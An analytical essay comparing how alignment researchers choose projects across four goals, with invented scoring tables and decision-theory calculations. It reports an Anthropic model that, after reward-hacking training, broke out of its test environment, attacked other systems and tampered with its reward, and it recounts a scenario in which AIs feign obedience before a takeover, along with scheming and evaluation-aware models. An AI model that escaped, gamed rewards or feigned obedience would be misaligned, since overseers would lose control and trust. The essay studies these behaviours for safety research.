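Anthropic's interpretability team has chosen its research programme on these grounds. The team used to focus on the long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into meaningful parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One project is to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down. This has become more urgent because Anthropic's recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another project is to investigate, after an incident, why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time. The team still does some basic science, but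 fully understanding networks is no longer its main aim.

Researchers who study social harms also start from systems in use, but most of them would choose different projects. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues published a statement opposing an open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. They objected to the letter's concern with hypothetical future minds and wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. Their examples included worker exploitation and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what they build and answer for its effects. Researchers who think this way consider a project good if it helps people whom a system is harming now, even if it teaches nothing about later systems.

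*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, is a well-known project of this kind. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 faces. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A year later, in *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. All three companies had reduced their error rates on darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies left out of the first audit had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, though nobody had measured those two companies before, so they may have improved as well.

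Shah and colleagues would have ruled this project out because the errors aren't severe in their sense and the programs made them unknowingly. A developer's team and a social-harms researcher can therefore both say they work on present deployments but agree on hardly any projects. Developers give low priority to harms that are widespread but not catastrophic, and to harms that no single company causes. Social-harms researchers give low priority to rehearsing for a takeover, and many of them would count most of the interpretability team's new programme as such rehearsal.

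### The objection that nobody can test it

People who work on present systems object that nobody can test work on superintelligence, so a researcher can be wrong for years without finding out. Shah and colleagues accept that some theoretical approaches could offer more robust and general guarantees, but they doubt that these approaches will be ready in time. They also think they can manage without them because they expect roughly continuous progress, in which gradual increases in computing power and research effort don't produce sudden large jumps in general ability. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but if each generation of systems is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can test and correct their methods before building the next.

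Someone aiming at superintelligence can reply that experiments aren't the only way to find a mistake. The compensation scheme for the off button looked reasonable until a few lines of algebra showed what was wrong with it. They can also say that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, because if nobody can safely produce the most important failure, choosing only projects that allow experiments means never working on it.

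Ability can grow continuously while its consequences change abruptly. A burglar may get a little better at opening safes every week, but on any given night the safe either opens or it doesn't. Similarly, a system might become able to overpower people after an improvement no larger than the one before. Tests run before that improvement would have been on a system that had to behave because it couldn't yet overpower people.

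This reply defends the importance of the problem better than it defends the research programme. The algebra showed that one design fails, but more than ten years later there is still no generally accepted design that works. The algebra also concerned agents that maximise a score, and it is unclear how closely language models fit that description. Applying a theorem about an idealised agent to real systems requires extrapolation, much as applying experimental results from present models to future ones does. The complaint about timing, which MIRI came to agree with, is harder to answer than the complaint about testing. A researcher who expects superintelligence to take decades has a much better reason to choose theory than one who expects it within a few years.

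### The objection that it solves the wrong problem

People who worry about superintelligence object in turn that work on present deployments solves the wrong problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and thought the company might make real progress on its ordinary engineering failures. But he didn't see how it could meet the challenges ahead while it treated alignment as a practical engineering problem, even if its engineering improved radically. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he makes a similar judgement about OpenAI's rival. He thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

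Part of the worry is that developers may be treating symptoms. A monitor that blocks a forbidden action doesn't change whatever made the model attempt it. This may be enough with a weak model, but with one that can outwit the monitor, the developers would have removed only the visible signs of the problem.

Anthropic agrees that containment and monitoring don't address why a model acted as it did, but says it studies causes too. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's released models behaved nearly as badly. The researchers had therefore found a cause that developers can remove, which they couldn't have found by thinking about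 ideal agents. Anthropic adds that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment, and that later incidents may have other causes.

The experiment counters the objection that present work only treats symptoms, but it doesn't show that the causes will be the same in a system far more capable than people. Developers can reply that the causes don't need to be the same, because they expect to keep finding and removing new ones in each generation. That plan works only if each generation gives some warning, and the record on that is mixed. When Anthropic later assessed the incidents, it found that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but describes the subject as unsettled science.

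Researchers on social harms have a simpler reply, since they never presented their work as practice for something else. A program that fails for a third of darker-skinned women is a problem for those women whatever happens later. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may still argue that the larger danger should come first, but a forecast alone won't settle whose problems should wait.

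Developers' safety teams do mean to prepare for stronger systems, and how they should choose projects depends largely on whether they will see a serious failure while they can still correct it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned from failures that their tests had missed, and they could pause the work in response. If future failures can be handled the same way, choosing projects that fix the latest failure is a good approach. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect that one failure will come from a system that nobody can pause.

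## Two goals that prepare for later work: more time and automated research

Some researchers work toward goals that would leave the alignment problem unsolved. One goal is to delay dangerous systems so that there is more time for governance. Another is to build AI systems that could do the remaining alignment research. Both are worth little unless someone or something later solves the problem. People who pursue the first goal assume that researchers and governments will use the extra time well, while those who pursue the second assume that AI systems will become trustworthy researchers before they become too dangerous to use.

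### The 2022 case for buying time

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, published shortly before ChatGPT came out, Akash Wasil, Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez (2022) argued that about half of alignment researchers should try to delay dangerous AI. They estimated that roughly 80% were trying to solve alignment directly and thought this should fall to about 50%. They also wanted about 30% of the people who recruit for the field to work on buying time.

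Their main reason was that a year's delay gives everyone in the field an extra year. A commenter called Emrik turned this into a formula. Suppose an average researcher does x units of alignment work a year, the field has p researchers, and dangerous AI is n years away. If the researcher could use those n years to delay it by m years, the two options contribute

direct research: x × n

buying time: x × m × p

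Buying time is better if the time one researcher gains (m) is greater than the time left (n) divided by the number of researchers (p). With 300 researchers and ten years left, one researcher would need to gain only about 12 days over the decade.

Another commenter, Linch, gave a calculation that favored research over buying time. There were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI. Someone who switched from research to buying time would be trying to slow down a group 100 times larger than the one they had left, so they would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify the switch.

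Emrik replied that the 30,000 cancel out, because they make success less likely whichever option the researcher chooses. Linch didn't think they would resist both options equally, since AI companies would readily adopt an alignment method that was cheap and easy to install but have strong reasons not to stop building. Emrik agreed, but added that a larger group also contains more people whom a good argument could persuade. Max Clarke thought the people really advancing each field numbered more like 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities, which would leave about 270 others in alignment free to try to influence those 3,000.

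The two calculations are compatible. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, persuading one of the 30,000 to stop for ten years would delay dangerous AI by about three hours. To gain 12 days, the researcher would have to persuade 100 people to stop, which matches Linch's ratio. Few people could do that through individual conversations, but a single safety standard at a large company might slow down thousands of people. The case for buying time therefore depends on finding decisions that affect many people. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time but still thought it was important to investigate.

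The formula also assumes that the attempt to gain time doesn't backfire. Clarke worried that a clumsy campaign could make machine learning researchers less willing to cooperate later, but thought that failed alignment research usually does no harm. RobertM, another commenter, doubted that technical work was so safe. He said that some efforts that began with alignment in mind, such as OpenAI, had advanced AI.

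Jan Kulveit, who also works on alignment, thought that anyone who would switch because of a forum post was probably a poor fit for the work. He thought the proposal looked like AI governance under a new name, from people who had made little effort to learn what others in that field already knew. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. This is a good objection to moving hundreds of people at once, but a weaker objection to a move by a researcher who already knows both subjects.

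Emrik's formula also leaves out what the field does with its extra time. If nobody is working on anything that could succeed, x is zero and the delay doesn't bring a solution any closer, although people would still be safe for longer. If research speeds up as the field grows or gets better tools, a year gained late may be worth several gained early.

### Projects that buy time

*Ways to buy time*, a follow-up by the same three people, assumes that the timing of dangerous AI depends largely on the culture of the leading companies, including how worried their staff are and whether they have practical ways to act on that worry. It therefore recommends talking to AI researchers, bringing them together with alignment researchers, finding flaws in the safety methods they trust, and demonstrating alignment failures in real models.

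Wasil and colleagues thought one or two good teams would be enough to organise events, but that five or more could work on demonstrations. One team could study whether a model earns higher ratings from people by deceiving them. Another could choose a task that people can score only roughly, train a model hard on those scores, and record what goes wrong.

They also pointed to a project led by Beth Barnes that later became the organisation METR. An outside group would test a model before release. The test would gain time only if someone acted on the result, for example if the company found that the model deceived people and delayed the release while it worked on a fix.

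Researchers whose goal is more time need to demonstrate a failure that changes the mind of a company director or an official, who may dismiss anything that happens only in a contrived experiment. But a researcher studying how deception arises may learn more from the contrived experiment, because it isolates the cause.

Persuasion can also damage the research. *Ways to buy time* quotes a complaint from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that people had distorted arguments about alignment to fit them into machine learning papers. He thought many readers were left confused about what would make AI safe. Wasil and his co-authors said they shared many of his concerns and wanted only people who understood the risks to do this kind of work.

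Four years later, the best-developed proposal for gaining time is aimed at governments. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that it will happen. Lawfare calls this approach "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go in practice.

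80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains two of the plan's principles. The first is to ban the very rapid progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. The other is to publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models, including the alignment techniques, so that safety researchers everywhere can build on it. Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

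A deal like this needs some way to catch cheating, and that creates work for technical researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes auditors who follow new chips from the factory to monitored data centres. In its fictional scenario, each government can account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. Nobody has achieved this, and even at that rate a country with a million chips could hide up to 15,000.

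Inspectors would also need to know what the monitored chips are doing. One method is to repeat part of the computation. The developer saves its model at regular intervals and records the data it used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun the training and see whether they get the same model. If the developer has lied about a fraction q of the intervals and the inspectors check k of them, the chance that they miss every lie is

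(1 − q)ᵏ

If the developer lied about 5% of the intervals, 60 checks would miss it about 5% of the time. But inspectors can't rerun training they don't know about, so these checks wouldn't catch training on hidden chips. Researchers could also build limits into the chips, or design a monitor that reports to the other government only whether a data centre is complying, without revealing the company's secrets.

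None of this work shows how to align a model. A researcher who wants more time may still prioritize it, because governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they can check compliance. If they never sign one, much of the work will be wasted.

### Aligning a system that can align its successor

The best-known early programme for automating alignment research was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 and led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left.

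The idea of automating safety research continued after the team ended. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic divided the work into three chapters based on how capable the strongest models are. People prepare during the first chapter, and AI systems start to do much of the safety research in the second.

The argument behind such plans has four premises:

1. People probably can't work out how to align a superintelligence before someone builds one.
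2. A much less capable system could do the alignment research that people do, and do it faster.
3. People can align that system well enough to rely on its research.
4. The system can align a slightly more capable successor, which can then do the same for the next one.

If all four are true, people working now need to align only the first automated researcher. Carlsmith similarly hopes that the weakest kind of superintelligence could help people decide how to go further, but the automated researcher would help earlier.

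Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together, because the system has to be clever enough to do the research but still easy enough to align. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny think that if people are going to rely completely on AI systems, it is safest to use systems only slightly above the minimum ability required. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme against people, and people can check more of their work. Waiting for cleverer systems may also add little speed, since systems no cleverer than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person.

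Premise 3 is hard to establish because much alignment research consists of long arguments that are difficult to check. A system that has learned to please its graders could write convincing but worthless research. Greenblatt and Stastny want systems that do careful work even when nobody can grade it, which requires both good intentions and good judgement.

Premise 4 relies on a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, wiser and more competent. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are ten generations, and each has a 5% chance of producing a successor that people can't trust. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the risk halves with each generation because the systems keep getting better at alignment, the chance rises to about 90%.

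Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, though they don't know how hard it is to reach. They tentatively put the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at more than 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals. But getting a good start is the difficult part. They mostly assume that the first systems aren't scheming, while acknowledging that preventing scheming is a large part of the difficulty. They also say that relying on AI systems in a rush carries huge risks and that more time would be far better.

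Complete reliance of this kind requires a handoff, the point at which people leave the further development and alignment of AI to AI systems. A researcher can favour automated alignment research without wanting a handoff. For example, AI systems might run the experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Redwood Research describes several such arrangements, including one in which people keep making the strategic decisions until later systems can be trusted with them. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that people will eventually be too slow to keep up.

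A handoff can also happen without anyone announcing it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People have handed over trust once the outcome depends on what the AI systems want, even if people still give the orders. His example is the AI takeover ending of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. From about September 2027, the AI systems in that ending are on course to take over. For at least several months afterwards, they pretend to be obedient while company heads and politicians keep giving instructions.

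### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

The most detailed plan for reaching a handoff is the alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote in 2026 as a supplement to *AI 2040*. Larsen also co-wrote the 2022 argument for buying time. The roadmap covers a much less favourable situation than the main scenario. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) orders plans by how much support they would need from governments and companies. Plan A needs the most, and the roadmap is for Plan C.

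Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. They also assume that its leaders take the risk of AI takeover seriously enough to slow down for several months despite serious downsides, but still lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Their roadmap divides what the company should do into four phases.

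| Phase | When it begins | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | Develop methods while AI systems are too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI more than triples the effective labour going into AI research, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | Get as much useful safety work as possible from AI systems that might be scheming |
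| Pause | AI reaches the minimum capability for handoff | Stop increasing general ability, and spend most of the lead on making the systems trustworthy and better at safety work |
| After handoff | The company hands over to its AI systems | The systems align their successors, deal with outside risks and decide on strategy |

A system has the minimum capability for handoff if it could take over both AI research and ongoing safety research once people had aligned it and improved a few of its narrow skills. This threshold concerns only ability, so a scheming system could meet it. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI would be speeding up AI research at that point is 5 to 100 times.

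The company waits until then to pause because more capable systems can do more safety research per month. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)^0.6

The exponent is below one because safety work is more confused and harder to check. When AI research labour is 3 times as productive, safety research is about 1.9 times as productive, and when AI research labour is 15 times as productive, safety research is about 5.1 times as productive. A six-month pause would therefore produce about a year of ordinary safety research at the earlier point and about two and a half years at the later one. But pausing later means the company has to live with more dangerous systems in the meantime.

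The same formula shows why automating the research isn't enough by itself. Without a pause, a month at the later point would bring 15 months' worth of labour on AI capabilities but only five on safety. The real gap may be smaller, since computing power limits how quickly extra labour can advance capabilities, and safety research probably depends more on labour. But if this picture is even roughly right, automation could leave safety research further behind.

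The company can't use its whole lead for the pause either, because its AI systems will need some of that time after the handoff. With a year's lead, it might pause for nine months and leave three for the systems. If it is only a month ahead and its systems need about that long, as in Greenblatt and Stastny's example, it has no time to pause. So if the lead is at the low end of what the roadmap assumes, the company may be unable to pause, and much of the plan depends on the pause.

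The roadmap gives high priority to testing whether AI systems can do research that is hard to check. A team could ask a model to rediscover an unpublished result, or train it on a limited set of texts and see which later ideas it can find. It could also give a model only what people knew in 2005, ask it for ideas about AI strategy, and judge them with hindsight. This work could speed up AI progress, because a system that reasons better about safety probably reasons better about other things too. Greenblatt and Larsen think it may still be worth doing, since a handoff needs those abilities, but they advise care.

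Those tests show little if the model is only pretending to be trustworthy. The roadmap therefore also favours experiments on stand-ins for a scheming model. Researchers can try to produce a real schemer by rigging the training process, train a model to act like one, or find a harmless behaviour with a similar structure. One experiment of the last kind used a model that expressed conservative opinions only when it was confident the user was conservative. Like a schemer, the model behaved differently depending on what it believed about its situation. Greenblatt and Larsen hope methods that work on such models will also work on real schemers, though they recognise that the results may not transfer.

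They call the roadmap a very rough draft and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome, because a company in this position wouldn't have the resources to be confident of safety. They expect real companies to act less sensibly than the roadmap suggests, probably building more capable systems too quickly and still believing they are in charge after people have become too slow to follow events. A project that depends on the company stopping at the right moment could therefore be useless even if the research succeeds.

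### Which comes first

Greenblatt and Larsen use extra time to support automated research. During the second and third phases, the company would use some of its AI labour to gain a longer lead, for instance by improving methods for verifying international agreements or by demonstrating risks to governments. They think AI may become very useful for some of this only well after the second phase begins. The company would use the time gained to make the handoff safer, and the AI systems would keep trying to gain more time after the handoff.

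Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, reverses the order. He hopes first for a worldwide pause or slowdown, even a half-hearted one, that lasts at least a few years. Researchers would use those years to do a lot of alignment work very quickly, and governments would become able to make difficult decisions about how to use advanced AI. He currently focuses on making people aware of the danger.

Arnold wants the slowdown first partly because he doubts that AI companies have the skill the research needs, which is reasoning very precisely about abstract concepts, many steps ahead. He doesn't think any major company has demonstrated this skill. He also expects decision-makers to miss many of the most important problems because those problems are hard to explain. If he is right, a company that pauses for six months could spend that time having its AI systems answer the wrong questions.

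He doesn't oppose using AI for research and has explored ways to do it himself. But he thinks that relying on AI tends to weaken people's judgement without their noticing, and that running many moderately superhuman systems would by default give those systems control of the future. He would use them carefully on narrow tasks. A supporter of the roadmap can reply that people wouldn't hand over until they had good evidence that the systems were trustworthy. But that reply depends on how good the evidence is, and the people judging it would be in a hurry.

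Plan A also puts the slowdown first and relies on AI labour. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems good enough at philosophical reasoning. Plan A would address this by giving many people years to work on the problem with AI systems of roughly human ability, while Greenblatt and Larsen's company would have months. Both plans could use the same experiments on the same models, but a method that takes three years to develop would be useful only in Plan A.

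The order also affects when people should work on verification. Under Plan A, governments need verification methods before they can enforce the slowdown, so people have to develop them without much help from stronger AI. Someone following the roadmap can leave more of that work to AI systems in the second phase and concentrate now on making sure those systems will do good work.

An organisation with enough staff could pursue both goals at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single project to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, includes both a team to verify international agreements and a plan for automated research. An individual researcher is less able to pursue both. Arnold himself accepts that there may be no pause, in which case people would have to do the alignment research even faster. One person who replied to him found this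 plausible and wanted more people to prepare for it.

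## How the four goals rank the same five projects

A researcher with a year or two to spend usually has to pick one project. Suppose the researcher has five to choose from and isn't sure which of the four goals matters most. The table scores each project from 0 to 10 on how much it would help with each goal. The scores are invented, and readers can change any they disagree with and redo the arithmetic.

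| Project | Superintelligence | Present deployments | Time | Automated research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: how goals survive self-improvement | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Agents: reducing unauthorised actions by deployed agents | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Verification: checking that countries keep to a slowdown agreement | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Grading: judging alignment research written by AI | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
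| Tests: alignment tests that models can't recognise as tests | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |

Theory scores 9 for superintelligence because a system that improves itself might lose the goals its developers gave it when people can no longer correct it. The agents project scores 9 for present deployments because agents have already acted on outside computer systems without permission. Verification scores 9 for time because governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they can catch cheating. Grading scores 9 for automated research because people can't rely on AI-written research unless they can tell good work from work that only looks good.

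The tests project doesn't score a 9 on any goal, but it helps somewhat with all of them. Developers need to know how a model will behave in use, governments need results they can base rules on, and anyone delegating research to AI systems needs evidence that those systems are trustworthy. Evaluation awareness can make tests unreliable for all three purposes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

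*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request odd enough to make a model suspicious in a test would probably do the same in real use, so the test is still a reasonable guide. An artificial-looking environment is a bigger problem, because the model won't meet it in deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries two remedies. A simulator drafts several versions of each step, revises them with advice from a copy of the model under test, and uses the most realistic one. For coding tasks, the researchers also run the model inside agent software like that used in real deployments. Combining the two made the tests more realistic than either did alone. The project still scores only 4 for superintelligence, because a far more capable system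 might recognise any test that people can build.

A researcher who cares about only one goal has an easy choice, because each goal ranks a different project first. The tests project comes second or joint second in every column, but it has the highest average.

### How sure a researcher has to be

The plain average gives each goal a weight of 0.25. A weight here is a credence, or degree of belief, that the goal is the one that matters most, so the four weights add up to 1. Suppose superintelligence has weight w and the other three goals share the rest equally. The scores are then

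theory: 9w + (0 + 1 + 3)(1 − w)/3

tests: 4w + (6 + 5 + 6)(1 − w)/3

These are equal when w is 13/28, or about 0.46, and above that theory is the better choice. The thresholds for the other goals are about 0.47 for the agents project under present deployments, 0.47 for grading under automated research, and 0.52 for verification under time. So a researcher needs to think one goal is roughly as likely as the other three together before that goal's project is a better choice than the tests.

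This depends on how a researcher spreads the rest of the weight. If they split their credence evenly between superintelligence and automated research, grading scores 6.5, theory 6 and the tests 5. The tests project does well when a researcher takes all four goals seriously. Someone unsure between two goals may do better with a project that is excellent for one and decent for the other.

Picking the most likely goal and ignoring the rest resembles "My Favorite Theory", a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that this rule's advice depends on how people happen to divide up the theories.

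Choosing a project by the goal with the most weight can make the choice depend on how the goals are divided. Suppose a researcher gives present deployments a weight of 0.4, superintelligence 0.3, and the other two goals 0.15 each. Present deployments has the most weight, so they work on agents. But developers' safety teams and researchers on social harms mean quite different things by that goal. If the researcher splits it into two goals weighted 0.2 each, superintelligence has the most weight and they should switch to theory, even though they have learned nothing new. The weighted average ranks the tests first either way, because splitting a goal doesn't change the average as long as the scores stay the same.

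MacAskill and colleagues also defend choosing an option that no theory ranks first. In one of their cases, Rebecca thinks it equally likely that a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a life of nearly pure pleasure, one of nearly pure study, or one with almost as much of each. The mixed life has only one fewer cocktail on the beach than the most pleasant life and one fewer morning of contemplation than the most studious, so it is clearly the sensible choice.

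The tests project is a much worse hedge than Rebecca's. Whichever goal turns out to matter most, the tests score three to five points below the best project for that goal. That loss may still be worth accepting under real uncertainty, but it is substantial, and a researcher who could easily settle the question of goals should try to do so first.

### Comparing what is at stake

A weighted average assumes that a point in one column is worth as much as a point in another. Someone could accept every score, give the goals equal weights, and still object that aligning superintelligence may decide whether everyone lives. If each superintelligence point counts k times as much as a point elsewhere, the totals are

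theory: 9k + 4

tests: 4k + 17

Theory comes first once k is above 2.6. That isn't a large number for someone comparing human extinction with a faulty product.

Credence and stakes affect the result only through their product, so high stakes can make up for a low credence. A researcher who gives superintelligence a credence of 10% and splits the rest equally among the other three goals will choose theory if k is above 7.8. If k is 100, a credence of about 0.9% is enough for theory to come first, and the researcher's views about the other goals hardly matter.

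Philosophers call this swamping. MacAskill and colleagues report Brian Hedden's example of a person unsure whether utilitarianism should maximize total or average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, so that total happiness doubled. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the person should support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters. Hedden thinks this is crazy, though some philosophers are inclined to accept it.

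More generally, the units may be arbitrary. If we multiplied the whole superintelligence column by ten, someone who cares only about superintelligence would still rank the projects the same way and accept the same gambles between them. So we can't tell from the column alone how its points compare with points for present deployments.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are still possible. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can use human welfare as a common unit. Some alignment goals can be compared in a similar way. People who want more time or automated research often want them to prevent a takeover, so a researcher could drop the points and estimate how much each project reduces the chance of one. Comparing the stakes then becomes mostly a factual question. This doesn't work for a researcher weighing takeover against software that fails for darker-skinned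 women today, because they also have to decide how those harms compare morally.

When people can't compare the stakes, they could give each goal an equal say. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss several ways to do this for moral theories. The "zero-one" rule gives every theory the same top score and the same bottom score. The invented table nearly follows this rule, since each column has a top score of 9 and a bottom score of 0 or 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair. For example, one could set the worst option in each column to 0 and make the column's scores add up to 1.

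Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the variance, which has the same effect as dividing each column by its standard deviation. In this example, all three methods keep the tests first and break the tie between grading and agents in favour of grading. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend rescaling over all the choices a person might face, because rescaling each short list separately can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

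Equal say has drawbacks too. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following a favourite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse by every theory the person takes seriously, and that variance normalisation has the same problem. For example, suppose a researcher is equally likely to favour either of two goals next year, and will then choose a project that gains the favoured goal one point and loses the other three points. Each goal is equally likely to gain one point or lose three, so on average each loses one. A researcher willing to compare the two goals would have avoided this by turning down such projects.

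*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the UK government's guidance on ranking policy options, recommends weighting each criterion by how much the difference between the best and worst options on it matters, not by the criterion's importance alone. These are called "swing weights". For example, safety matters a great deal when buying a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them.

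For a researcher, this means asking what moving from a 1 to a 9 in the superintelligence column would achieve. Perhaps aligning superintelligence matters far more than anything else, but the best theory project would change the odds of success by only one in a million, while the agents project would prevent real break-ins next year. If a 9 means only "the best project available for this goal", the scores hide that difference. Swing weights take it into account, but they require someone to estimate how much the theory project would change the odds.

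### If every stage has to succeed

The weighted average treats the goals as rivals, but they could also be stages in one process. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that present deployments stay safe enough for work to continue. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that AI systems carry out trustworthy alignment research, and if that happens, a 0.2 chance that it leads to an aligned superintelligence. These numbers are invented too. The chance that everything goes well is

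0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08

Suppose a project can add 0.05 to any one of these chances.

| Stage improved | Calculation | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Safe deployment | 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.085 |
| Trustworthy AI research | 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.2 | 0.088 |
| Aligned superintelligence | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.10 |

The gain is 0.05 multiplied by the other two stages' chances of success, so it is largest at the stage least likely to succeed. To do as much good as the superintelligence project, work on deployment would have to raise that stage's chance from 0.8 to 1, making failure there impossible. Work on AI research would have to raise that stage's chance from 0.5 to 0.625.

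People who accept this picture want all the stages to succeed, so they no longer have to decide which goal is the real one. They disagree about which stage is weakest. Someone who expects aligning superintelligence to be fairly easy once AI systems do good research might swap the 0.5 and the 0.2, and would then work on AI research.

But researchers have to estimate how much they can improve each stage as well as how likely it is to fail, because the weakest stage isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose a year's effort would instead increase the chance of success at any one stage by a tenth of its present value, to 0.88, 0.55 or 0.22. The overall chance of success would then rise to 0.088 whichever stage the researcher chose. If the weakest stage is weak because nobody knows how to make progress on it, effort there may achieve even less.

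More time could help with several stages in this model, though it isn't a stage itself. A delay that added 0.02 to each stage's chance of success would raise the overall chance to about 0.094, more than adding 0.05 to deployment or AI research alone would. That is a good argument for verification if the people working on the other stages would use the time well.

The model is also too strict for some people. If researchers could align superintelligence without trustworthy AI research, they could still succeed after failing at the middle stage. Someone who wants to reduce present harms for its own sake would still value safe deployment even if a later stage failed.

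### Where real scores would come from

Real scores are hard to get, but *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is at least one serious attempt. It asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. It covered 105 areas, 76 of which received enough answers to be ranked. The table shows the area closest to each of the five projects, though the matches are loose. Debate, for example, is a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge.

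| Project | Closest area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Agents | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Verification | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 49 |
| Grading | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Tests | Detecting hidden capabilities, including deliberate underperformance | 4.38 | 4.25 | 6 |

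The five areas rank in the same order as the projects in the invented column for present deployments. That may partly be coincidence, but the survey's definitions also favour that order. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. It counted as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this disadvantages long-term work. The harm threshold also doesn't account for how far a harm exceeds it, so an accident that kills 200 people meets it just as human extinction does.

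A researcher therefore can't treat these ratings as neutral and add their own weights, because the definitions already favour some goals over others. They would need a separate rating for each goal, and experts might still disagree. In the survey, the combined variance was only 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities but 1.93 for hardware verification, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Only six or seven people rated hardware verification, so one or two unusual answers could account for much of the variance. The survey answers also date from December 2024 to March 2025, before the 2026 incidents with agents.

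Experts also disagree about the stakes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the typical estimate of expected harm was "substantial", but the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Misalignment was among the more disputed risks, partly because there is no historical record to calibrate estimates against. The study didn't cover how well any remedy would work, so it could help estimate the stakes but not score the projects.

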